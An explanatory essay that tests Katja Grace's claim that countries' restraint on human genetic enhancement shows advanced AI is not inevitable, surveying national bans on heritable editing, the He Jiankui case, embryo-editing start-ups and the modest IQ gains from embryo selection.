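# Human genetic enhancement as evidence that advanced AI is not inevitable

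## Grace's example and the argument it serves

Human genetic enhancement is genetic change or selection meant to improve a trait, such as height or intelligence, beyond preventing or treating disease. Hardly any country appears to pursue it. People now cite this apparent restraint as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI), where many accept the inevitability claim, which is that someone will build any sufficiently valuable technology whatever others decide. If countries passed up the chance to improve their own populations, perhaps they could also pass up superintelligence, an AI system better than any human at essentially all cognitive tasks.

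Katja Grace, co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, a project that gathers empirical evidence on questions about the future of AI, compared AI to human genetic enhancement in one parenthesis of a long essay. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, wrote for people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone but who, in her experience, had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She could "go either way" on near-term attempts to slow AI and mainly wanted people to think about them. One obstacle was the belief that technology is "a kind of inevitable path along which the world must tread". She countered it with a list of ten kinds of technology or research that she guessed were valuable and that seemed to move far slower than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and new recreational drugs, and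 its sixth item is human reproduction.

The belief Grace was attacking has committed defenders. The automation start-up Mechanize published an essay whose main claims, according to a rebuttal by the Cosmos Institute, include that humanity does not control its technological trajectory and that full automation is inevitable.

### What "genetic manipulation of humans" covers

Grace's phrase covers several techniques. Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so descendants can inherit the change. Somatic editing changes DNA in an existing patient's body cells, and descendants do not inherit the change. Both can use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence.

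In embryo selection, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and tests them, and the parents choose which to implant. This doesn't change any embryo's DNA. For a disease caused by a single gene, the test looks for that gene. For a trait like height, it must rely on a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. Cloning, which Grace lists beside genetic manipulation, copies an existing person's DNA without improving it.

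Genetic editing and selection can each be used for enhancement or for medicine. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts "carefully done gene therapy and genetic selection" among the things people have already achieved, so Grace's description cannot be right about all genetic work on humans. It may be right about heritable editing, and about enhancement by any method.

### The parenthesis and its logic

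Grace describes genetic manipulation of humans as "economically valuable" but "to my knowledge barely pursued across different countries". She says this is the case "without explicit coordination between those countries", even though the technology "would make those countries more competitive". She mentions the exception of someone in China (the scientist He Jiankui) who used CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it.

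Grace's hedges are worth keeping because she used "to my knowledge" to signal that she had not surveyed the world's laws and laboratories, and "barely" to allow for some activity. She did not hedge her claim about competitiveness, which is at least as hard to establish.

"Without explicit coordination" is also a stronger claim than "without a treaty", because governments and scientists can coordinate explicitly through joint declarations, shared guidelines or a conference that asks everyone to stop. If they did so over human embryos, Grace's wording would be wrong even if no country had signed anything binding. The weaker thesis of uncoordinated restraint, that many countries held back for their own reasons and without a binding agreement, could still be true.

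Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. If the inevitability claim is true, people pursue a technology wherever the incentive is large.
2. The incentive to alter human genes was large.
3. People, and countries in particular, pursued it only slightly.
4. So a large incentive does not settle whether anyone builds a technology.

The argument is valid, but its success depends on the facts, including whether the incentive is real and whether anyone is in a position to benefit from it. A defender of inevitability can reply that the technology was not valuable enough. That reply is fair if value can be measured independently of whether anyone pursued the technology. If the only evidence of sufficient value is that someone went ahead, the inevitability claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

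The restraint has to be real too, meaning that people could have gone further and chose not to. A country that lacks a working technique is not restraining itself. But later observers can also overlook real restraint, because abandoned technologies end up as obscure footnotes and people tend to assume they never would have worked. Matthijs Maas described this problem in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay Grace credits as partial inspiration for her list. He found many candidates, from radiological weapons to atomic aircraft, that states dropped or never built although many people at the time thought them inevitable. Some did look unworkable or too expensive. States gave up others because of bureaucratic infighting, and a few because of real concern about risk or public pressure.

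Step 4 would follow even if every country had signed a treaty, because the incentive would still not have been enough to get the technology developed. Grace needs the absence of coordination to answer a different objection, that slowing AI is hopeless because it would require a worldwide agreement, including large and hostile states. A technology that countries left alone without such an agreement is a good answer to that objection.

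Finally, the case has to resemble AI closely enough to be evidence about it. Step 4 is only the claim that incentives are not always decisive, so they could still be decisive for AI.

### Soon, eventually, or everyone

People who call a technology inevitable can mean at least three things, and a single case of restraint bears on them very differently.

They may mean that someone will build it *soon*, which is the version that worries people about AI. In a note, Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, who thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. A valuable technology that people could have developed but left alone for decades would refute this version as a general law. Heritable editing is an awkward example because He Jiankui did it. Sandberg, on the opposite side from Grace,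 cites him and Elizabeth Parrish, who undertook somatic gene therapy for enhancement, as evidence that individuals will go ahead without state oversight. Both readings are defensible, depending on what "build" means. He Jiankui gave a first demonstration, but nobody has built a programme large enough to make a country more competitive, which is what Grace was writing about.

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that someone will build it *eventually*. Grace links the belief she is criticising to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg summarises it as "If something is doable, eventually somebody will do it", and his examples involve long delays. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries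 before the helicopter. Charles Babbage conceived a calculating machine in the 1820s, and it took engineers until 1991 to build most of it. No period of restraint can refute this version of the claim, since its defender can always ask for more time. Grace does not really dispute it for AI. She grants that people probably won't avoid artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, forever, and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. But she argues that a couple of years would be worth having, and that regulation and public distaste often delay things for much longer.

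The claim that advanced AI is inevitable may also mean that everyone who can build it will, because whoever abstains falls behind. Grace's remark about competitiveness addresses this version. If "everyone" is meant literally, one capable country that abstains is enough to refute the claim. Refuting the looser claim that most competitors will join in requires many abstainers, which Grace's example provides if her phrase "across different countries" is accurate. He Jiankui's case does little to weaken her argument here, since his own country imprisoned him.

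The genetic example is strongest against the claim that rivalry forces every country to build advanced AI. It is also some evidence against the claim that advanced AI will inevitably be built soon, depending on what counts as building it, but no evidence against the claim that it will inevitably be built eventually.

### Coordination without agreements

If countries made no explicit agreement, something else must explain why they behaved alike. Grace thinks most coordinated behaviour is nothing like the usual picture of coordination, which she describes as a central pact among every party in the world, each of which would gain by cheating.

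Grace's simplest case is eating sand. The whole world coordinates on eating barely any because almost nobody has an interest in eating it and almost everybody knows this. Victorian dress is more puzzling. Grace suggests that historic clothes are arguably more attractive than modern ones, yet even people who strongly agree will not wear them in the street without an excuse such as a party. Nobody would blame them morally, but wearing such clothes is unconventional, and each person's conformity makes it odder for the next person to deviate. In other cases, enough people condemn a practice that even those who see nothing wrong with it stay away. Such a norm can persist even after people stop agreeing with the reasons for it, if they also fear punishment for failing to punish others.

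Grace argues that local regulation can coordinate the world in the same way, without central organisation, "as long as it grew up in different places similarly", either because governments have similar interests or because norms spread from one place to another. Her impression is that this has happened with many of the technologies on her list, and that countries with quite different cultures ended up with similar kinds of caution. But if thirty governments took their view from the same few scientists, or from each other, their laws should count as closer to one decision than to thirty independent ones.

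Some of these mechanisms support her argument better than others. If genetic enhancement is like eating sand, and countries leave it alone because they would gain nothing from it, then it was never a valuable technology and the inevitability claim does not apply to it. Sandberg thinks the bans on human reproductive cloning succeeded for this reason, "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". The genetic example works only if enhancement is more like Victorian dress, where an attraction remains but a norm overrides it.

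Grace argues that if AI is likely enough to kill the people who build it, building it is like eating sand, which people avoid because it is not in their interest. Accurate information about the danger might then be most of what people need to coordinate against building it. If that information doesn't spread, she relies instead on stigma and similar local rules. The example of human genetic enhancement can support only this second part of her argument.

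### A candidate nobody had investigated

Grace did not develop the example further in the essay. When the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea asked her for precedents in a 2023 episode, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she talked mostly about medicine and about the 1970s, when biologists explicitly coordinated to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and then met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules. On human genetics, she said only that genetic things are "somewhat notable, especially with humans".

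Her organisation, AI Impacts, did study some of the other candidates. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. The researchers want to record how much value the actor gave up in each case and what caused the restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in October 2023, lists three cases they had investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. They put the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that of nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. "Genetic engineering of humans" appears with airships and nanotechnology among plausible cases "that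 we have not investigated".

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) reviewed the cases with numbers and concluded that social norms can be a strong brake, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. But even in these cases it was often unclear who could have profited, which he called the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. The same doubt applies to genetic enhancement, because a country that paid for it would wait decades for the children to grow up.

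Others have since used the example with varying confidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten conditional probabilities to estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. One was the probability that humans would not deliberately stall the technology. As precedents for stalling, they cited human cloning "since the 1990s" and germline editing "since about 2017", along with biological weapons and nuclear power. They still thought humans probably would not stall AGI, and put the chance at 70%, because of its likely benefits to the economy and everyday life.

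Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, was much bolder in an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He said that heads of AI companies tell him privately that superintelligence is "kind of inevitable". In response, he asked the interviewer to imagine how much money could be made by creating a million clones of him and tweaking their DNA to improve them. According to Tegmark, scientists and the public discussed such things in the 1970s and found them disgusting, and stigma and eventually a ban followed. He concluded that "we can do it again".

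Tegmark's argument differs from Grace's. He treats cloning and editing together, and the incentive he describes is a seller's profit, whereas hers was a country's competitive position. He also gives a cause that her parenthesis leaves out, which is disgust that hardened into law. Technologists have misjudged cloning before. Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, recalls a 1997 magazine's case that cloning was the future, and an essay in the June issue by Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, that likened fear of clones to racism. But Tegmark's dates are a problem, because Sandberg places the wave of condemnation and bans after Dolly the sheep, the clone whose birth scientists announced in 1997. In the 1970s nobody could have cloned a person or edited an embryo, so nobody gave up a usable technology by rejecting the idea.

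## What countries forbade, and who broke ranks

Grace claims in a parenthesis that countries held back from altering human genes and that they did so without explicit coordination. The historical record supports the first claim better than the second.

### Bans that came before the technique

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 is biologists' best-known act of restraint. They discussed laboratory hazards, mainly the risk that bacteria or viruses carrying spliced DNA would escape and make someone ill. They agreed on containment rules, and most of the research went ahead. The conference had little to do with improving people, so it is not evidence that anyone in the 1970s renounced enhancement.

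Legislatures began to forbid heritable changes around 1990. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of that year makes artificially altering the genetic information of a human germline cell punishable by up to five years in prison. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, also from 1990, required licences for work on embryos. More bans followed after the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997. Legislators wanted to prevent human cloning, but some wrote laws broad enough to cover gene editing. Australia's ban on heritable alterations, for example, is in its Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act of 2002.

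Araki and Ishii (2014), in *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, reported that 13 of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells prohibited germline modification. The fourteenth, the United States, left it to regulators. Nobody had yet reported editing a human embryo, so these laws had not required anyone to give up much.

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China used CRISPR on discarded embryos that could not have developed into babies, targeting a gene behind the blood disease beta-thalassaemia. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) report in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that most Western scientists disapproved of the experiment, while the Chinese bioethicist Qiu Renzong defended it as basic research. But Qiu thought heritable editing and genetic enhancement should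 stay forbidden.

That December, the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers supported laboratory research. They considered it "irresponsible" to go on to heritable editing until scientists knew more about its safety and there was "broad societal consensus", according to Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*

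### Seventy-five prohibitions

The fullest count of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), examined 106 countries and found that 96 had some relevant policy document (a statute, guideline or treaty). Seventy-five prohibited heritable editing, and none expressly permitted it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, 70 countries prohibited it outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and three had rules too unclear to classify. The other 28 had no policy on it. The centre is an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, and two of the survey's four authors work there, but they published the legal texts so that anyone can check them.

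Enhancement is prohibited in 75 countries rather than 70, because the five countries with exceptions allow them only for medical purposes. The law texts for those five, Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates, are in Baylis and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*. Panama, for instance, sets a prison term of two to six years for altering a person's genotype for any reason except to remove or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness.

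Some of the texts address enhancement directly. India's 2017 research guidelines call it unethical to use genetic engineering to improve intelligence or memory, even if scientists one day identify the genes. Iran's guidelines also prohibit genetic manipulation for enhancement. A Greek law bars the use of genetic technology for political or military purposes, the closest any of these rules comes to addressing the competition between countries that Grace had in mind. According to the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Panama go beyond embryos and forbid somatic editing for purposes that might look like enhancement.

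The count gives equal weight to very different rules, such as a German criminal statute and an Indian ethics guideline. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) notes that guidelines are less enforceable and easier to amend. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn classified the texts as written and did not try to predict how courts would apply them, as they explained in a reply to a critic, *Response to Levrier re: Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2021). Most of these laws also don't cover embryo selection, which American companies already sell.

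### Article 13 and the claim of no coordination

The Council of Europe opened a treaty, the Oviedo Convention, for signature in April 1997. Article 13 allows interventions on the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. The first condition rules out enhancement, even by somatic editing, and the second rules out heritable editing, even to prevent disease.

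The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 ratifications, the latest by Armenia in October 2025. Britain, Germany and Russia have never signed, nor has the United States, which was eligible to. China does not appear on the chart. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed in the 1990s but never ratified.

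EU law binds some countries that the convention does not. Article 90 of the 2014 regulation on clinical trials forbids gene therapy trials that modify a subject's germline genetic identity, and it applies in every member state, including Germany, Italy and Sweden. But it governs trials of medicines, so it might not apply to a clinic that offered editing outside a trial.

Grace's "without explicit coordination" is therefore wrong about much of Europe. It is also doubtful elsewhere, since scientists explicitly coordinated at the 2015 summit, which American, British and Chinese academies hosted. The weaker claim of uncoordinated restraint holds up better. Of the 75 countries with prohibitions in 2020, 46 had not ratified the Oviedo Convention, and no treaty obliges the United States, China or Britain to keep its ban. When the Center for Genetics and Society announced the survey's results, Marcy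 Darnovsky, who co-wrote the survey, said only that a global agreement "could be within reach".

Countries also influenced one another's views. The cloning laws of South Africa, Nigeria and Zambia use nearly the same words about manipulating genetic material and "embryo splitting". Malta's ban on altering germline cells closely follows Germany's, and Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have the same rule against the "programmed selection of individuals". Russia's health ministry called clinical embryo editing premature and said it was working on the issue partly through "the formation of a global consensus position". Grace thought caution spreads this way, and this influence means the 75 prohibitions reflect far fewer than 75 independent decisions.

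### How the United States, Britain and China restrain editing

The US Congress restricts heritable editing through two conditions in its spending laws, but has never made it a crime. The first, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos. The second forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money acknowledging an application for a trial that involves an intentionally modified embryo. The law treats any such application as never received, and since trials need the agency's approval, nobody can lawfully begin one. Private laboratories can still edit embryos in many states as long as they don't start a pregnancy. Both conditions lapse unless Congress renews them in later spending bills, so the American ban is the easiest of the three to lose through inaction.

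Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, bans placing an embryo with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA in a woman. A specialised regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, can license laboratory research on embryos up to 14 days old. In 2015 Parliament made one exception to the ban, allowing mitochondrial donation to prevent mitochondrial disease. The child gets nuclear DNA from its parents and healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, which mothers pass on, so this too is a heritable genetic change.

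China relied on ministerial ethics rules. Its 2003 guidelines on embryonic stem cell research prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos but, as Zou and colleagues point out, set no criminal penalty. This was still the case in 2018.

### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV relies on to enter cells, and his team transferred edited embryos to start pregnancies. His stated aim was to protect the children from HIV, but doctors could already prevent transmission from parents in other ways. Critics objected that the technology was too new and that the change amounted to enhancement (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). If they were right that it was enhancement, the first known heritable edit was also the first attempt at enhancement by that method, though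 nobody has shown that it made the children immune.

According to Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, news of the birth of gene-edited twin girls broke on 25 November 2018, days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. At the summit, He Jiankui disclosed that another woman was pregnant with a third edited child. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing the experiment.

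The summit's organisers said the risks were too great to permit clinical trials, but that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them. Some critics took this as a retreat from the demand for societal consensus. In 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and others, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a temporary global moratorium on all clinical uses. They argued that the decision belonged to societies as a whole, not to scientists or doctors.

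On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine without a licence. It convicted two colleagues of the same offence, sentencing one to two years and the other to a suspended term of 18 months. According to Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, no other charge was available because no Chinese law prohibited gene editing. Liu considers the sentence mild and cites maximum penalties for similar conduct of ten years in Britain and 20 in France.

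The government then closed the gap. In May 2020 China's legislature added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the new Civil Code, and in December it made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime. Ethics guidelines issued in July 2024 forbid any clinical research on heritable editing for now, calling it irresponsible. They would allow researchers to reconsider once safety is settled and there is broad social consensus. Zou and colleagues read the guidelines as friendlier to innovation than earlier policy.

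China's response is the best evidence for Grace's first claim. China had leading researchers, a crude but usable technique and weak rules, and one of its scientists had already produced the first gene-edited babies. A government determined to win a genetic race could have taken over the work, but China's government made it a crime. Russia is a smaller example. The biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he had not obtained approval from the Russian authorities and did not go ahead. In both countries, though, embryo editing immediately offered only a risky medical procedure for a few families, so neither government had to turn down a proven way of making its population more capable.

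### Start-ups and a withdrawn guideline

The next challenge came from private companies in the United States. Bootstrap Bio of California wanted to eliminate inherited diseases or "enhance desirable traits", according to a summary of Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Its founder said on a podcast that stopping people getting sick was not enough and that "we want to make peoples' lives actually better", NPR's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* reported. Manhattan Genomics of New York spoke only of ending genetic disease. A third company, Preventive, raised $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could prevent disease safely.

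Two of the three companies have stopped work. Bootstrap Bio did so in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed abruptly soon after naming its scientific advisers that October. They cited money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Cathy Tie, a founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started another company, Origin Genomics. In September 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the new company was using cells in New York to test its technology for repairing defective genes.

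None of these companies has announced a pregnancy. American law allows their laboratory work but blocks the step that would produce a child, so they are not breaking a ban. Their existence does show that some investors see value in the technology. The sums invested are tiny for an industry that would supposedly decide which countries prosper, but it is hard to tell whether other investors stayed away because of the law, the stigma or the lack of anything yet to sell.

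South Africa came closest to officially allowing heritable editing. Legal scholars there had proposed that the country regulate it instead of banning it, leave the choice to parents, and treat harmless non-medical uses the same way. The national research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, ethicists and patient advocates objected. The council maintains that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorised heritable editing as therapy. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 ended without a decision, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued there that reproductive autonomy under the constitution should cover heritable editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction.

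Others want tighter rules. In 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global ban, citing safety, lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Their members include major biotechnology companies, the firms best placed to develop the technology. These companies may support a ban partly because another scandal could hurt the somatic therapies they already sell.

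### Why they held back

Safety is the reason people give most often. Brokowski tabulated 61 ethics statements that governments, academies, companies and other groups issued between 2015 and 2018. Fifty-seven raised safety, while only 15 explicitly said that enhancement should be off limits for the time being. An unsafe edit could harm a child for life and pass to later generations, and doctors can't withdraw it the way they can stop a drug trial.

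Restraint based on safety concerns should weaken as the technique improves, and among experts it already has. Brokowski cites the German Ethics Council's observation that the default was shifting from forbidding heritable editing while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Most of this loosening concerns serious disease, but Rosemann and colleagues report that in 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that using heritable editing to shape future people's traits could be ethical under certain conditions.

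The memory of eugenics would give countries a reason to refuse even a safe technique, and it has clearly influenced some of their laws. France's Civil Code prohibits any eugenic practice that aims to organise the selection of persons, Chile bans all eugenic practices except genetic counselling, and Belgium forbids treatments that amplify non-pathological traits. These laws show what legislators wanted to be seen rejecting, but not how they would have voted if enhancement had worked and a rival had been using it.

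Governments could enforce their choice through medical licensing. An edited embryo becomes a child only if a clinic transfers it and a woman carries it, and in most rich countries the state licenses the clinic and the doctors. Even in China, where editing itself was not yet a crime, prosecutors could get He Jiankui convicted under the law on medical practice. Governments can also withhold public funding. Both the American budget conditions and China's main science fund deny money to heritable editing, though this works less well against a company with private investors.

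Clinics can also move to countries with looser rules, and a committee of the US National Academies warned of such "regulatory havens". They already exist for three-person IVF, the technique behind mitochondrial donation, which national bans did not contain once it worked well enough to sell. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients, according to a STAT investigation that Emma McDonald Kennedy summarised for the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026.

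The public distinguishes medicine from enhancement more sharply than experts do. In 2019 and 2020, the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 20 places about changing a baby's genetic characteristics. A median of 70% thought it appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 14% thought it appropriate for making the baby more intelligent. If governments follow their voters, enhancement would stay forbidden in most of these places even after editing became safe. India was the exception, with 64% approving of editing for intelligence. Yet India's guidelines forbid researchers from trying to improve intelligence, among other traits, so public disapproval cannot explain the restraint in every country.

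## How much a country would gain from enhancement

A simpler explanation for the restraint is that countries had little to gain, because nobody could use genetics to make a population noticeably more capable.

Intelligence is the trait most likely to give a country an advantage. A country could try to raise intelligence by editing embryos or by selecting among them.

### Why nobody can edit embryos for intelligence

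Thousands of DNA variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers look for them by comparing the DNA of huge numbers of people with their test results. One of the largest studies covered about 270,000 people, and the polygenic score built from it predicts about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*.

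Editing embryos to improve test results would require knowing which variants affect those results, not just which ones correlate with them. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant may correlate with test results only because it sits near one that affects them. A polygenic score can still use that variant as a marker, but editing it alone would not change the results. An editor would also have to change a great many causal variants in one embryo without doing harm.

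CRISPR, which He Jiankui used, is a poor tool for editing embryos. It cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin them, which early human embryos often fail to do. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that when Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University tried CRISPR on embryos, it mostly failed, deleting large sections of chromosomes and sometimes whole ones. *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks* (2026) also reports that chromosomes were often left unrepaired or were repaired incorrectly.

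Base editing is gentler, nicking one strand and changing a single DNA letter. In June 2026 Egli's team posted a detailed test of it in human embryos, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim et al., 2026). At one site they disabled PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol. At the other, in the paired genes HBG1 and HBG2, they introduced a natural variant that eases sickle cell disease. They chose these genes because researchers had already studied editing them in body cells. They did not start any pregnancies.

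The team first injected the editor as messenger RNA, which the cell uses to make the editing protein. Of the 25 cells they sampled, 76% had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 52% in both of HBG1 and 68% in both of HBG2. But none of the 19 embryos they followed got beyond the first few cell divisions. Injecting the finished protein was less harmful, and 8 of 25 embryos reached the stages normally seen four to six days after fertilisation. With this method, 61% of cells had both copies of PCSK9 edited, 23% had one and 16% had neither.

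Those percentages do not show whether all the cells in an embryo carried the same edit. In seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell, they did not. This condition, called mosaicism, is a problem for anyone hoping to make a baby because a clinic could not reliably detect it. Clinics test a few cells from the outer layer of the embryo, and the fetus grows from the inner ones. The editor also changed DNA in the wrong places. For the HBG edit, the researchers found unintended changes at 11 of the 14 suspect sites they examined, and the worst site was changed in about 37% of the DNA they read. The PCSK9 edit caused almost none, so the error rate depends heavily on the target. Base editors can also alter letters right beside the intended one. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes in mouse embryos.

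In the June version of their study, Jerabek and colleagues reported no large deletions after base editing. By the time *Nature* published it in September, they had found some, although far fewer than with CRISPR. Egli told AZoLifeSciences that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients. Jerabek doubts that the problems will be easy to fix, because every editing tool has to damage DNA to change it.

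These results were for edits at two sites. If someone attempted ten edits, and each independently succeeded in both copies in 61% of cells, fewer than 1% of cells would have all ten. Raising intelligence noticeably would probably take many more than ten edits, and nobody has a reliable list of what to change. So no country has turned down a working way to edit its children for intelligence.

### What choosing among embryos can add

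Embryo selection avoids this damage, and clinics can already do it. Its weakness is that parents can choose only among the embryos they have. The expected gain in IQ points from picking the embryo with the highest polygenic score is about

15 × k × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's results spread. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the polygenic score explains across the population. Siblings differ by only about half as much genetic variance as the population does, hence the division by two. The remaining term, k, is how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos should score. (Formally, it is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.)

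With ten embryos, k is about 1.54. If R² is 0.10, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 points. Other assumptions give these gains:

| Embryos | k | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from 10 to 100 adds about as much as going from 2 to 10.

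Published estimates vary mainly because they are based on different values of R². Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which amounts to an R² of 0.5, ten times that of the standard published score. Karavani and colleagues used the scores available in 2019 and got about 2.5 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulated 100,000 families with ten embryos each. The gain was about 3.5 points with the score then current, which explained 4.9% of the variance. It was 6 points with a score that explained 14%, which a large study of siblings had suggested was the limit within families for any score of this kind. For comparison, one person's results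 on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

A ceiling of 6 points may be too low. Many genetic studies use short tests that measure ability imprecisely, so a genetic score may predict ability better than it predicts the test result. If a test has a reliability of 0.6, an R² of 0.10 for the result implies about 0.17 for the underlying ability, and the gain from selecting among ten embryos rises from 5 points to nearly 7. Companies may also have better genetic scores than published ones, but even an R² of 0.20 would yield only about 7 points.

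In practice, the gain is likely to be smaller than the formula gives. Ten healthy embryos is an optimistic assumption, and the best-scoring one may not lead to a birth. Scores also tend to predict less well within families, because part of what they pick up across the population is the effect of upbringing. Parents who pass on certain variants also tend to provide certain kinds of home, and all of a couple's embryos would share the same home. Scores developed mostly from people of European descent predict less well for everyone else.

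Selection can have side effects too, because the same variants influence several traits. Gusev estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. Parents who also select against disease have to give up some of the gain in IQ.

Research on disease screening also suggests limited gains. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo and colleagues, 2024) treats the published benefits as best-case figures that practical limits will reduce. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) compared choosing real embryos by their breast cancer risk score with choosing them by ordinary quality grading. The two choices typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the paper did not recommend the screening on its own for routine care. Nobody has yet followed children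 chosen for intelligence into adulthood, so the 5-point gain remains a prediction.

### From one child to a country

Suppose that 2% of a country's births, roughly IVF's current share in the United States, came from selected embryos, and that each child gained the full 5 points. The average for everyone born that year would rise by 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points. If people work for 40 years, one year's births make up about a fortieth of the workforce, so the first cohort with selected births would raise the workforce's average by only 0.0025 points.

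A government would also have to wait decades for the benefits. *New cause area*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for putting more resources into genetic enhancement, and one commenter objected that an enhanced child would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years. Economists discount later benefits because money available now can earn a return. At 5% a year, a benefit 25 years away is worth 1/1.05²⁵ as much as the same benefit today, or about 30%. At 3% it is worth about 48%. Delay alone would not deter governments, since they pay for schools, whose benefits also arrive late, but selection reaches only families who use IVF, whereas schools reach nearly every child.

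Countries that want cleverer citizens have cheaper options. Another commenter claimed that a charity working against lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. Even at a hundred times that cost, reducing lead poisoning would be far cheaper than IVF. More schooling also raises IQ, as Gusev points out.

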